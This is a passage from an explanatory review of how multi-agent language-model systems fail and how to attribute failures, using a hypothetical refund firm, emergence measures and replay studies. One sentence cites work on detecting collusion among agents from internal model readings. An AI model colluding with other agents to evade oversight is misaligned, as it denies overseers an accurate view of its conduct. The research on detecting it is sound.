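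Comparisons between systems also suggest that organisation affects which failures occur. When both systems used GPT-4o, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two groups but 1.56 times as many verification failures. The model mattered too, since MetaGPT had 39% fewer design failures with GPT-4o than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A failure mode can also appear in a run that succeeds. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents conducting investigations and found incorrect checking in 66% of failed runs with Gemini 3 Flash and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. Finding an incorrect check in the trace of a failed run is therefore only weak evidence that the check caused the failure.

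MAST doesn't cover every arrangement either. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep private information and work for different parties, and lists some failures with no counterpart in MAST, such as a capability that the other agents never discover. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) easily matched two of its three case studies to MAST. In the third, agents seeking consensus settled near a midpoint, and no single failure mode fitted well.

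### Does a near-perfect sorting prove anything?

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a 2026 working paper from the business school INSEAD, argues that the problems of organising are the same whether the members are people or machines. Its main evidence is that the failures in MAST's 1,642 traces can be sorted "almost perfectly" into those problems.

The number of traces makes this sound stronger than it is, because MAST groups them into 14 failure modes and only those modes have to be sorted. The categories are also very broad. When a member of any system fails at its part, someone probably gave it the wrong task, gave the task to the wrong member, gave it no reason to do the task well, or didn't tell it something it needed to know. Losing the conversation history is clearly an information problem, but an agent that disobeys its role could belong under allocation, rewards or information,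 depending on why it disobeyed.

How much the sorting should persuade us depends on how likely it would be if the theory were no use for explaining agents. Suppose a near-perfect sorting has a 95% chance if the theory is useful and a 90% chance if it isn't. Someone who began at even odds should then move to:

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

Those chances are guesses, but the update stays small as long as they are close together.

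The evidence would be stronger if several people sorted the failures independently and put them in the same categories. Single agents also repeat steps, lose track of their context and stop too early, so it would also help to sort their failures. If those fit the categories equally well, the sorting shows little about groups. The most useful test would be whether a failure's category predicts which repair works. Giving ChatDev's chief executive agent the last word changes the allocation of a decision, and adding a check changes the division of labour. Both repairs helped, but nobody compared them with repairs aimed at a different problem.

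Even if the sorting proves little, the four problems can still be a good checklist, because an investigator who works through them is less likely to overlook a task that nobody was assigned. The working paper leaves open which solutions will suit AI agents.

### Explaining an organisation

*Perspectives on the Explanation of Organizations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues) proposes explaining an organisation by its purpose, structure, function and regulation. The refund firm's purpose is to pay valid refunds and refuse the rest. Its structure is the roles of planner, worker, checker and supervisor, and the relations among them. Its function is how the work gets done, including how the planner assigns requests. Its regulation is the rules on what members may and must do, such as the refund policy and the $500 limit.

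They also distinguish four kinds of organisation, which differ in who can explain them:

- An emergent organisation forms without its members being aware of it, as in an ant colony. Only an outside observer can describe it.
- In an agent-centred organisation, members recognise some patterns of cooperation from where they stand, so their explanations may conflict.
- A designed organisation follows a specification that a designer has built into the agents. The agents can't reason about it, but the designer can explain why it is that way.
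- In an organisation-centred one, the agents can read the specification and use it to decide what to do, and sometimes change it. This allows the fullest range of explanations.

The refund firm is mostly designed, but some of its behaviour was emergent. The specification required the checker to compare drafts with the policy. Nobody specified that a worker's note should override the policy, yet the agents behaved as if it did. Yan and colleagues separate an organisation's specification from its state, which is what the organisation is like while it runs. Someone who read only the firm's prompts would miss the agents' reliance on the notes, which someone who read only the traces might mistake for a rule the firm had chosen.

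Language models make the line between designed and organisation-centred less clear, because an agent can read any description of the firm that is in its context. It could then answer questions about the organisation, though not always accurately. Yan and colleagues accept that agents, like people, choose which factors to mention. The checker might, for example, cite "the ruling on opened goods" without mentioning that a worker wrote it.

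Their case for a separate kind of explanation is less convincing. They describe an organisation whose productivity falls because one operator postpones a task and a manager follows a new procedure, though nobody intends the fall. The example shows that the members' intentions don't explain the result, but a structural individualist could still explain it by what the members did and how they affected one another.

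### One agent with the same budget

A group of agents may outperform a single agent because it uses more computing rather than because of how it is organised. Several agents usually produce more text than one, and a model often does better when it can reason for longer or try several times. If one agent with the same amount of computing does as well as the group, the extra computing explains the group's success. Xian and colleagues call an organisational principle constructive if it improves average performance over a baseline principle, so whether a principle counts as constructive depends on the baseline chosen.

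Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, illustrates this with results from Choi and colleagues on 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. A single run was right 67.0% of the time, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. But a majority vote among five separate answers, with no debate, reached 74.7%. In percentage points, and allowing for rounding:

debate − single run = (vote − single run) + (debate − vote)

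4.5 ≈ 7.6 − 3.1

The debate's whole advantage came from having more answers, and the discussion itself made the result slightly worse. The vote needed less computing than the debate because it used only the debaters' first answers. A baseline that does as well with less computing is enough to show that communication didn't help. To show that communication did help, the debate would have to beat a baseline that uses at least as much computing as it does.

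Across nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single pass and the study also reported a baseline that used several samples. Against that stronger baseline, the advantage remained in 70 comparisons and disappeared in the other 53, though some of the 70 may reflect a baseline that used less computing. In eight of the nine studies, multi-agent systems did worse on average than sampled or budget-matched baselines. The ninth used another type of baseline and favoured multi-agent systems.

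*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares one agent with five multi-agent designs, using a reasoning budget fixed in advance. Four models were tested on questions that require combining several facts. The table shows average accuracy across the four models and two sets of questions.

| Budget in thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential steps | Parallel subtasks | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
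|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

A budget of 100 tokens is too small for useful reasoning. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent did better on average than every group. At 10,000 tokens, it was almost level with three of the groups, including a team with two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic.

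Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a result from information theory. Let C be everything the single agent can see, M the messages that agents write from C, and Y the right answer. Then:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

I(Y; C) is the amount of information the context C carries about the answer Y. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises, so passing messages between agents can lose information but can't add any. The argument for a single agent assumes that it makes full use of C. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the context with random tokens, the single agent still did better. At 70%, the sequential design was clearly better.

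Groups also had some advantages when the text was intact. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a budget of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% on the harder questions and the single agent scored 41.9%. A single agent told to analyse the question before answering scored 45.5%, which closes most of the gap. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also cites a study of tool-use tasks by Kim and colleagues, in which adding agents stopped improving results once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks.

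These results are good evidence against crediting an organisation with every gain over a single pass, but much weaker evidence that organisations don't explain behaviour, because two systems can have similar scores and fail on different questions. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,175 questions, Tran and Kiela found 124 that only the single agent got right and 72 that only the sequential design did. The single agent tended to consider too few possibilities, while the sequential agents considered more and sometimes drifted from the question. Zhu and Cai cite similar drift in long debates. Two runs of the same system might also differ on some of these 196 questions, but the patterns of error suggest that the organisation accounts for part of the difference.

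The way agents are organised can also explain why they do worse than a single agent would. If the engineers gave all the refund roles to one agent with the same budget and it made only 10 wrong payments instead of 40, dividing the work among several agents would account for the other 30. If it also made 40, the separate agents would matter less, but the routine of writing down rulings and reusing them could still be the cause. The engineers could test this by wiping the single agent's notes every night.

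Tran and Kiela's single agent didn't play several roles, and their conclusions don't cover tasks with tools or safety constraints. In their tests, the single agent could see everything the group could, which a firm may not allow. It might keep customers' bank details from the agents that read their emails, or require a person to approve large payments. Merging those roles would change what the firm permits as well as how it organises the work, so equal scores on a reasoning test wouldn't show that the division of labour is unnecessary.

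## Measuring whether a group of agents acts as one unit

Replays can show whether agents depend on one another, but investigators often have only a log of what each agent did. They can use information theory to look for group behaviour in such a log, by measuring how well the agents' actions predict an outcome and whether the prediction requires considering several agents together.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

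The information that X carries about an outcome Y is the uncertainty that learning X removes:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before learning X, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty left afterwards. Both are in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and seeing the result removes it.

Suppose the refund firm gives every request to both workers and involves the supervisor only if they disagree. Each worker approves half the requests at random, independently of the other. Whether they disagree is the exclusive-or of their decisions. The chance of disagreement is 50%, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Learning the first worker's decision leaves the chance at 50%, because the second is equally likely to approve or reject. Each decision alone therefore carries 0 bits about whether they disagree, but both together carry 1 bit.

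Now suppose that the second worker copies the first, and the outcome is whether they approve. Either decision alone determines the outcome, so each gives 1 bit of information about it. Both together still give only 1 bit, because the second decision repeats the first.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to separate these cases, called partial information decomposition. Redundant information is available from either agent, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together:

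I(X₁; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁

I(X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

The disagreement is purely synergistic and the copied decision is purely redundant. Most cases are mixed, and then the equations don't give an answer, because there are three of them and four unknowns. Somebody has to add a rule. A common one sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of the two agents' individual amounts. Williams and Beer's own rule takes the smaller amount separately for each possible outcome and then averages. The two rules agree on these four cases, in which each agent approves half the time:

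| Outcome to predict | One agent | Both agents | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decision that one worker makes and the other copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether two independent workers disagree | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Whether a worker and the checker, deciding independently, both approve | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The full pair of decisions by two independent workers | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

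The last row looks wrong. Each worker reveals its own decision and nothing about the other's, so we would expect one unique bit from each and no synergy. But because each worker provides one bit, the rules count one bit as shared, even though the two bits are about different things. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that Williams and Beer's rule doesn't fully capture redundancy, and proposes another.

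The alternatives have problems too. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, proved that one attractive rule for two sources can't be extended to more sources within Williams and Beer's scheme without making some amounts negative. Different rules can also give different answers. In the third row, the minimum rules give 0.50 bits of synergy, while Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, get 0.31 bits with a method based on what one could disclose without revealing either agent's decision. The amount of synergy therefore depends on the definition chosen.

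### A score for the whole group

The number of terms grows so fast that, according to Riedl and Rosas, the full decomposition is impractical for six or more sources. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, offer a shortcut, known as the practical criterion. The investigator chooses a group variable V, which is calculated from what all the agents are doing, and computes:

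Ψ = I(V_t; V_{t+ℓ}) − Σₖ I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+ℓ})

X_{k,t} is what agent k does at time t, and ℓ is how far ahead the prediction looks. The first term measures how well the group variable predicts its own future. The sum adds up how well each agent's behaviour alone predicts that future. If Ψ is above zero, the group variable contains predictive information that no single agent has, and Rosas and colleagues call the variable causally emergent.

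A score below zero doesn't show the opposite, because the sum counts redundant information repeatedly. Suppose ten agents each hold two bits. The first bit is the same for everyone and never changes. The second bits change at random every round, except that the number of agents holding a 1 always stays odd or always stays even. Let V record the shared bit and whether that number is odd or even. V predicts its own future perfectly, which is worth 2 bits. Each agent alone can predict only the shared bit, so:

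Ψ = 2 − (10 × 1) = −8

There is still one bit of synergy, since predicting odd or even requires all ten agents. The score misses it because it subtracts the shared bit ten times instead of once.

*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by adding back what the sum overcounted. Here, adding nine bits gives −8 + 9 = 1, the right answer. Information may also be shared by only some of the agents, so there are further corrections for smaller groups, which take more computing. The corrections also require choosing a rule for redundancy, which the original score avoids.

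Rosas and colleagues' simulation of ten flocking birds shows the same weakness. They used the flock's centre as the group variable and varied how strongly the birds avoided one another. With strong avoidance, the birds scattered and the centre became hard to predict. With no avoidance, they circled together, and the score was again negative because each bird's position already predicted the centre well. The score was positive only at intermediate levels of avoidance. Rosas and colleagues say that the negative result for the tightest flock is inconclusive.

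### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applies these ideas to groups of ten agents playing a guessing game. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, every agent learns only whether the total was too high or too low. The agents can't send messages or see one another's guesses, and they don't know how many others there are.

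The game is hard for agents that all behave alike. If the target is 237 and all ten agents guess the same number, the total is always a multiple of ten, so the group may swing between 230 and 240 forever. Seven agents guessing 24 and three guessing 23 would succeed, but no agent can tell from the feedback which number to pick.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. In the third condition, each agent received a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might guess and adjust its guesses to complement the group.

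He expressed each guess as its distance from an equal share of the target, and used the group's total error as V. He sorted the values into two categories, high and low, because short runs contain too little data for finer ones. Besides the practical criterion, he used a pair test and a triple test. The pair test measures the synergy between two agents' current guesses in predicting their next two guesses. The triple test measures how well three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error. He compared the results with those from versions of the data in which he had shuffled the rounds.

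| | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion above its shuffled baseline | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| Groups with significant synergy in pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Triples predict the group's error | p = 0.97 | p = 0.85 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

(A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.)

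All three conditions showed signs of emergence. But only the agents told to think about the others reached what Riedl calls stable coordination, in which a few agents' guesses reliably predict how the whole group will do next. Even then, three agents predicted the group's error no better than the best two. Riedl concludes that the stability came from pairs of agents aligning rather than from anything that required three. Lasting differences between agents, such as a tendency to guess high, were more common when agents had personas and most common when they were also told to think about the others.

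Overall success did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). Since e^0.24 ≈ 1.27, each extra unit of redundancy increased the odds ratio associated with synergy by about 27%, and vice versa. Riedl interprets this to mean that a group needs agents that work towards the same goal while doing different things.

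Groups stop playing when they win, so failing groups play longer and have more time to develop patterns. This could make synergy look harmful, so Riedl measured only the first ten rounds. About 23% of groups had finished by then, and he reweighted the rest to compensate.

He repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per condition.

| Model | Success: plain | Success: persona | Success: persona and thinking about others | Practical criterion, all groups combined |
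|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | p = 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | p = 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | p = 0.66 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | p = 0.0002 |

Personas may have helped Gemini and Qwen3. But with three of the four models, groups told to think about the other agents did worse than groups given only personas. Qwen3 agents sometimes got stuck reasoning repeatedly about what the others were doing, until Riedl added an instruction to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering. Other tests gave stronger signs of emergence than the last column does, including for Gemini.

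### How strong is the evidence?

Only about 3.5% of the individual GPT-4.1 runs were significant on the practical criterion at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 5%. But when Riedl combined the p-values from all 600 runs, the result was highly significant. This can happen if many groups score slightly above their shuffled versions and few score far above them. The median excess was small, at 0.07 bits after Riedl removed trends over time. This is reasonable evidence of a weak general tendency. But someone investigating an incident usually has one run to explain, and the score would rarely show whether that group had acted as a unit.

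The pair test found more, but it has the problem in the last row of the table of four cases. Its outcome is the pair's next two guesses. If two agents ignore each other and each repeats its own last guess, high or low, both minimum rules give one bit of synergy despite the lack of coordination. Riedl used both rules, so their agreement doesn't rule out this error. Shuffling may not remove it either, because according to his appendix, he moved blocks of rounds for all the agents together, which also disrupts each agent's own habits. Some of the measured synergy could therefore be spurious, but we can't tell from this how much.

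The results also depend on the baseline. When Riedl used three categories instead of two and removed a steady trend from each agent's guesses, the pair test detected synergy in the plain and persona conditions but not in the third (p = 0.99). When he instead subtracted the behaviour of a simple program that always guesses the midpoint, only the third condition showed synergy (p = 0.025). He considers the second baseline stricter because it removes what agents would do without coordinating. That is a good reason to prefer it, but the result weakens the claim that all three conditions show emergence.

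The tests on pairs and triples could also miss synergy among larger groups. In the odd-or-even example, any nine of the ten agents together carry no information about whether the number is odd or even. The practical criterion can detect such patterns, but only if the investigator chooses the right V.

Riedl also tested only one task, which suits synergy unusually well because identical agents usually fail at it. All five models date from 2025 or earlier. The agents instructed to think about others always had personas too, so we don't know whether the instruction works alone. It also suggested roles, such as guessing higher or lower, so the agents may have differed partly because they were told to.

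### Prediction and influence

The name "causal emergence" is slightly misleading. Rosas and colleagues explain that, for data collected without intervention, "causal" means only that one thing helps to predict another. A group of agents can therefore score high even if the agents never affect one another.

Suppose a scheduler outside the group tosses a coin each Monday to decide whether the firm's two workers will handle the same kind of request all week or different kinds. Every morning, it tosses another coin to decide whether the first worker gets electronics or clothes. Let V be whether the two workers have the same kind of request. Within each week, today's V predicts tomorrow's perfectly, so over many weeks it carries 1 bit of information about tomorrow's V. Neither worker's own assignment predicts anything about tomorrow's V, so Ψ = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, even though neither worker affects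 the other. The scheduler is a common cause of both workers' assignments, just as shared weights are a common cause of the behaviour of unconnected copies of a model.

The score also depends on what we choose to predict. If V is whether both workers have electronics, Ψ falls from 1 bit to about 0.07, with the same workers and scheduler. If V is the first worker's assignment, Ψ can't be above zero, because the score subtracts everything that worker predicts. Riedl tried a second group variable, a weighted combination of the guesses that captures as much of their variation as possible. This is a sensible check, but it can't cover every variable someone might reasonably choose.

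In Riedl's game, we know from the design that the agents affect one another. If one agent changes its guess, the feedback may change from "too low" to "too high", and all ten agents will respond. This link exists in every condition, whatever the score. However, all ten receive the same feedback, so some of their alignment may just be similar responses to one signal.

Influence without synergy is the more serious problem for choosing a unit. Simplify the misreading in the refund firm's notes file to one lasting yes-or-no rule that both workers and the checker follow, and let V be the rule they apply. Each agent then predicts the group's future as well as the whole group does:

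Ψ = 1 − (3 × 1) = −2

Yet these three agents and their file are the best unit for explaining the week's total. Three unconnected copies of a model with the same built-in misreading would also score −2. Correcting for redundancy raises both scores to zero, so telling the two groups apart would require an intervention, such as removing the file.

Synergy and causal unity are different properties, because parts that depend on one another can become more alike. In the convention experiments, for example, a group that has agreed on one letter is highly redundant, even if its members agreed only because they interacted. An investigator who accepted only synergy as evidence of a group would miss many failures that spread by copying.

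### Riedl and Rosas's defence

In an October 2026 paper, Riedl and Rosas defend information decomposition as a common standard for claims about emergence. They think researchers who say a system is "more than the sum of its parts" often mean different things, which makes their claims hard to compare or dispute. Under their proposal, a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They apply this standard to the parts of a language model, to groups of agents and to people working with AI.

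They answer the objection that simpler measures would be enough by saying that they don't want to replace those measures. Many simpler measures mix synergy with redundancy, and the decomposition helps to identify what each measure captures. They also accept that parts of a network, groups of agents and human teams work by very different mechanisms, but think that comparing how these systems share information could still produce testable predictions.

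They acknowledge most of the limits that matter here. The theory doesn't specify how to choose the parts, the outcome, the time gap or the redundancy rule, so an investigator has to justify each choice and should try alternatives. A negative Ψ is inconclusive, and a positive one may reflect the choice of group variable if the agents individually predict almost nothing, as with the scheduler. Correlations alone don't support causal claims, and a pattern that involves many agents at once doesn't prove that its underlying mechanism also involves many agents at once.

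These are good rules, but Riedl's experiment doesn't meet all of them. For example, Riedl and Rosas recommend a second redundancy measure from a different family, which could give a different result from the first, but Riedl's two measures are both minimum rules. Riedl and Rosas also recommend checking the calculation on simple cases with known answers, including one where the minimum rule and an alternative give different results.

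Their account of the experiment is also more favourable than the results justify. They leave out that only 3.5% of single runs were significant. They also say that telling agents to think about one another shifts a group towards synergy, but that condition had the fewest groups with significant synergy in the main pair test, and Riedl attributed the condition's stability to the agents' information becoming more redundant. Because Riedl ran the experiment and Rosas helped develop the theory, their agreement isn't independent support for either.

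Riedl and Rosas distinguish detecting synergy from locating it, finding its cause, controlling it and using it to make predictions. Riedl assigned prompts at random, which supports the claim that changing the prompt changed how the agents' guesses related to one another, but doesn't show that those relations caused groups to succeed. He estimated that the instruction raised the chance of success by 3.4 percentage points through its effect on synergy, but the 95% interval just included zero (p = 0.053).

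Investigators may be able to use readings from inside the models as well as the agents' visible actions. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) combined such readings from several models into statistics about the group, and found that no single statistic worked best across all their tasks.

For now, these measures are most useful for suggesting which groups to test. If the refund firm's engineers found in the logs that the checker's decisions had begun to predict the same errors as the workers' decisions, they would have a reason to look for a link between them. They would still need to cut the checker off from the notes file to find out whether the file was responsible.

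## Tracing a failure to a step, an agent or an arrangement

When a run fails, engineers usually have its trace, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results. Failure attribution is the task of working out from the trace which agent was responsible and at which step it went wrong. The task determines the unit of analysis in advance, because every answer has to be an agent and a step.

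*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the task along with a benchmark for it, Who&When. The benchmark has 184 failed runs. In 126 of them an algorithm had generated the team of agents, and in the other 58 people had designed it by hand. Annotators marked one agent and one step in each run. They were looking for the decisive error, the earliest step at which correcting that action alone would have turned failure into success. *ReCast* (2026) uses a similar definition, which is roughly:

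t* = min{t : the run succeeds if we correct step t and continue from there}

In 2025, the best single method for locating the source of a failure was to have a language model read the trace. It identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the responsible step only about 14% of the time.

### Where accuracy stands

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, put the best published step accuracy on Who&When at about 52% for the algorithm-generated teams and 28% for the hand-designed ones, up from 25.5% and 8.8% in the original results. They also tried rules that ignore the content of the trace. Always naming the first step is right 16% of the time for the algorithm-generated teams, and always naming the last step is right 12% of the time for the hand-designed ones, above the original 8.8%.

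Models trained to trace failures tend to do better than general-purpose ones. *AgenTracer*, with 8 billion parameters, beat much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro by up to 18.18%, and *StepFinder* (2026) found that models designed for sequences generally beat language models. *ASCon* (2026) reports 82% for identifying the agent and 64% for identifying the step, though on a different test set. The step is harder to identify partly because a run has more steps than agents.

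High scores can also come from quirks of a benchmark. *Who&When Pro* has 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting an error, so its makers know where the error is. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that in one group of these runs the agent's recorded reasoning nearly always stopped at the injected error. A rule that picked the last step with any recorded reasoning, regardless of its content, was right 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored between 56% and 59%. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when the runs had extra reasoning after the error. On another benchmark, which includes failures that were not injected, GPT-4.1 was right 50% of the time and the best method was right 62% of the time.

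These figures suggest that a good method in late 2026 finds the marked step about half the time, and less often in runs like the hand-designed ones in Who&When.

### One culprit

Even a perfect score would only mean agreement with labels that name a single step. *ReCast* calls the root cause "unique by definition", and it is unique because the definition includes the word "earliest". In the headphones refund, correcting either the worker's draft or the checker's pass would have stopped the payment. Under the definition, the draft is the root cause because it came first.

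The week's total fits the definition less well. If success means no wrong payments, probably no single correction would achieve it, since about 5 remain even with a nightly wipe. If success means 10 or fewer, keeping the worker from writing its note would probably be enough, which makes the note the decisive error. But that answer leaves out how long the notes lasted and who could read them. The firm had settled both before the week began, so neither appears in the trace as an agent's action.

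Naagarajan and Streif used replay to check how often failures have a decisive step. Of 596 failed runs in which an agent served simulated airline or retail customers, only 66 (11%) contained an action that made the goal unreachable. In the rest, the agent gave up or stopped while it could still have succeeded, and by convention the decisive-step label goes near the end of the run. For another agent, working on telecom tasks, the share with a decisive step was 87%. They also report that 81% of 143 traces in a separate dataset had more than one marked error.

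*CausalFlow* (2026), by contrast, reports that only one to three steps determined the wrong outcome in many of its failed runs. This is a good reason to look for a few important steps, but those steps may belong to different agents.

Some researchers have made the task less restrictive. Aegis, another benchmark that Xu and Gao examined, requires the set of faulty agents, and GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set in 21% of conversations. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) suggests allowing answers that include several agents, several steps or a causal chain. *Verifying the Verifiers* examines whether the fault lies with the agent or with its assigned task. When an answer can include several causes, people will want to know how much each one contributed.

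### Dividing the credit

When each change was made separately in the refund replays, the nightly wipe prevented 35 of the original 40 wrong payments and blinding the checker to the notes prevented 28. These numbers add up to more than 40, but the two changes together prevented only 36.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains that when a failure needs two things together, removing either one prevents it, so each looks fully responsible. Each looks much less responsible if we start from the repaired deployment, which makes 4 wrong payments. Letting the notes last adds 8 wrong payments and giving the checker access adds 1, but doing both adds 36.

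Shah's remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing up a joint result. One makes the changes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each adds when its turn comes. Two changes have two orders:

| Order | Prevented by wiping the notes | Prevented by blinding the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Wipe first | 35 | 1 |
| Blind the checker first | 8 | 28 |
| Average | 21.5 | 14.5 |

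The shares add up to 36, the number of wrong payments the two changes prevent together. The other 4 would happen even with both changes, so they are assigned to neither. Suppose one team at the firm decides how long notes last and another decides what the checker may read. If the firm wants to split the cost of the 36 payments between them, a split of 21.5 to 14.5 would be reasonable, because it doesn't depend on which change is considered first.

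But it would be a mistake to read the shares as a description of what the notes and the checker's access do. No replay shows the wipe preventing 21.5 wrong payments. It prevents 35 if the checker can read the notes and 8 if it can't. The same shares also fit deployments that work quite differently:

| Deployment | Wipe alone prevents | Blinding alone prevents | Both prevent | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
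| The refund week | 35 | 28 | 36 | 21.5 and 14.5 |
| Each change works independently | 21.5 | 14.5 | 36 | 21.5 and 14.5 |
| The changes work mainly together | 7 | 0 | 36 | 21.5 and 14.5 |

If the firm can make only one change, a nightly wipe is an excellent choice in the refund week but a poor one in the last deployment. An engineer who knew only the shares couldn't distinguish the two cases.

The shares also depend on how the engineers count the changes. Suppose two settings can each switch on the nightly wipe, and the engineers list them as two changes. Blinding the checker now comes first in only a third of the orders, so its share falls from 14.5 to (28 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 10, even though nothing about the checker is different.

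Shah tested his method on invented systems with known answers. In one, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, and the method gave those steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and a third step almost nothing. This is good evidence that the method calculates shares correctly, but a few shares may not fully describe how real agents fail.

### Two sufficient errors, and a backup

Changing one thing at a time can miss a cause. Suppose both workers independently misread the rule on Monday, and each writes the same ruling in the notes file. Deleting either note alone changes nothing, because the other is enough to mislead everyone. By the single-change test, neither note is a cause of the 40 wrong payments.

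Philosophers call this overdetermination. The engineers can detect it by deleting both notes in the same replay. If the total falls from 40 to 5, the two notes together explain the difference, and the explanation has to mention both workers who wrote them. The Shapley value gives each note half of the difference of 35, or 17.5. It would give the same split if the error had needed both notes, in which case deleting either one would have prevented it. The firm would want to know which of these was true, but it can't tell from the shares.

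Backups cause a different problem, which philosophers call pre-emption. Suppose the planner sends every refused request to the other worker for a second opinion. The first worker wrongly approves the headphones refund, so the second worker never sees the request, but it would have approved the refund too. Correcting the first worker's draft therefore wouldn't have saved the $80, even though the checker passed that draft and the second worker did nothing.

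The trace shows whose draft reached the checker. The engineers can confirm this by switching off second opinions and then correcting the first worker's draft. If the payment stops, that draft produced it.

Whether the backup belongs in the explanation depends on the question. It played no part in this $80 payment. But to explain why the deployment so reliably pays for opened headphones, we have to include both workers and the rule about second opinions, because correcting only one worker would make little difference.

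### Explaining a whole run

Older methods of explaining AI take one input and one output, such as a job advertisement and the label "IT", and score how much each word contributed to the label. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, argue that explanations of an agent should address its trajectory, the whole sequence of states, actions and observations. One reason, given in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, is that small errors early in a plan can grow as later tasks build on them.

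If we treat the checker's decision to pass the headphones draft as a single output, we might explain it by the sentence in the notes that the checker relied on. To explain the whole run, we also need to find out who wrote that sentence, why it was still in the file, and why nothing later corrected it.

Chaduvula and colleagues studied 50 runs in which an agent based on OpenAI's o4-mini handled airline customers' requests. A GPT-5 judge checked each trace for six kinds of fault, without information about whether the run had succeeded. One fault was losing track of the state of the task, for example by acting on a constraint that no longer applied. The judge found this fault in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Runs with the fault succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it. Incorrect tool calls were more common in successful runs (45.2%) than in failed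 ones (31.6%).

The paper concludes that losing track "reduces success probability by 49%", but its data can't support this causal claim, because difficult requests might make an agent both lose track and fail. The sample is also small, and the percentages imply 19 failures and 31 successes, while the paper elsewhere reports 22 and 28. The result is useful for deciding where to look for a cause, but it is weaker evidence of what the cause is.

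They also trained a simple model to predict success from the six faults, then ranked the faults with SHAP, which applies Shapley values to a model's inputs. They acknowledge that the ranking explains the simple model's predictions, not why any particular run failed.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, use replay to describe a whole run. They restart a coding agent many times from different points in a failed run and count how often it goes on to succeed. If V(t) is the chance of success after step t, then:

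loss at step t = V(t − 1) − V(t)

In a failed run, these losses add up to the chance of success at the start. If an agent starts with a 60% chance and one step takes it from 50% to 20%, that step accounts for half the loss. Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if a single step accounts for at least half the loss, and erosion otherwise. They also had four language models mark the first mistake in each run, and about two-thirds of the marks were in erosion runs, where blaming one step leaves most of the loss unexplained.

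### Replay and transcripts

At about two-thirds of the steps marked as mistakes from reading transcripts, the agent's chance of success didn't drop, and only 7 of 188 answers named the step where it dropped most. The two newest models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, marked a mistake in at least 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded. Restarting the agent at the point chosen from the replays raised its estimated chance of success from 44% to 57%, but restarting at a marked step didn't help.

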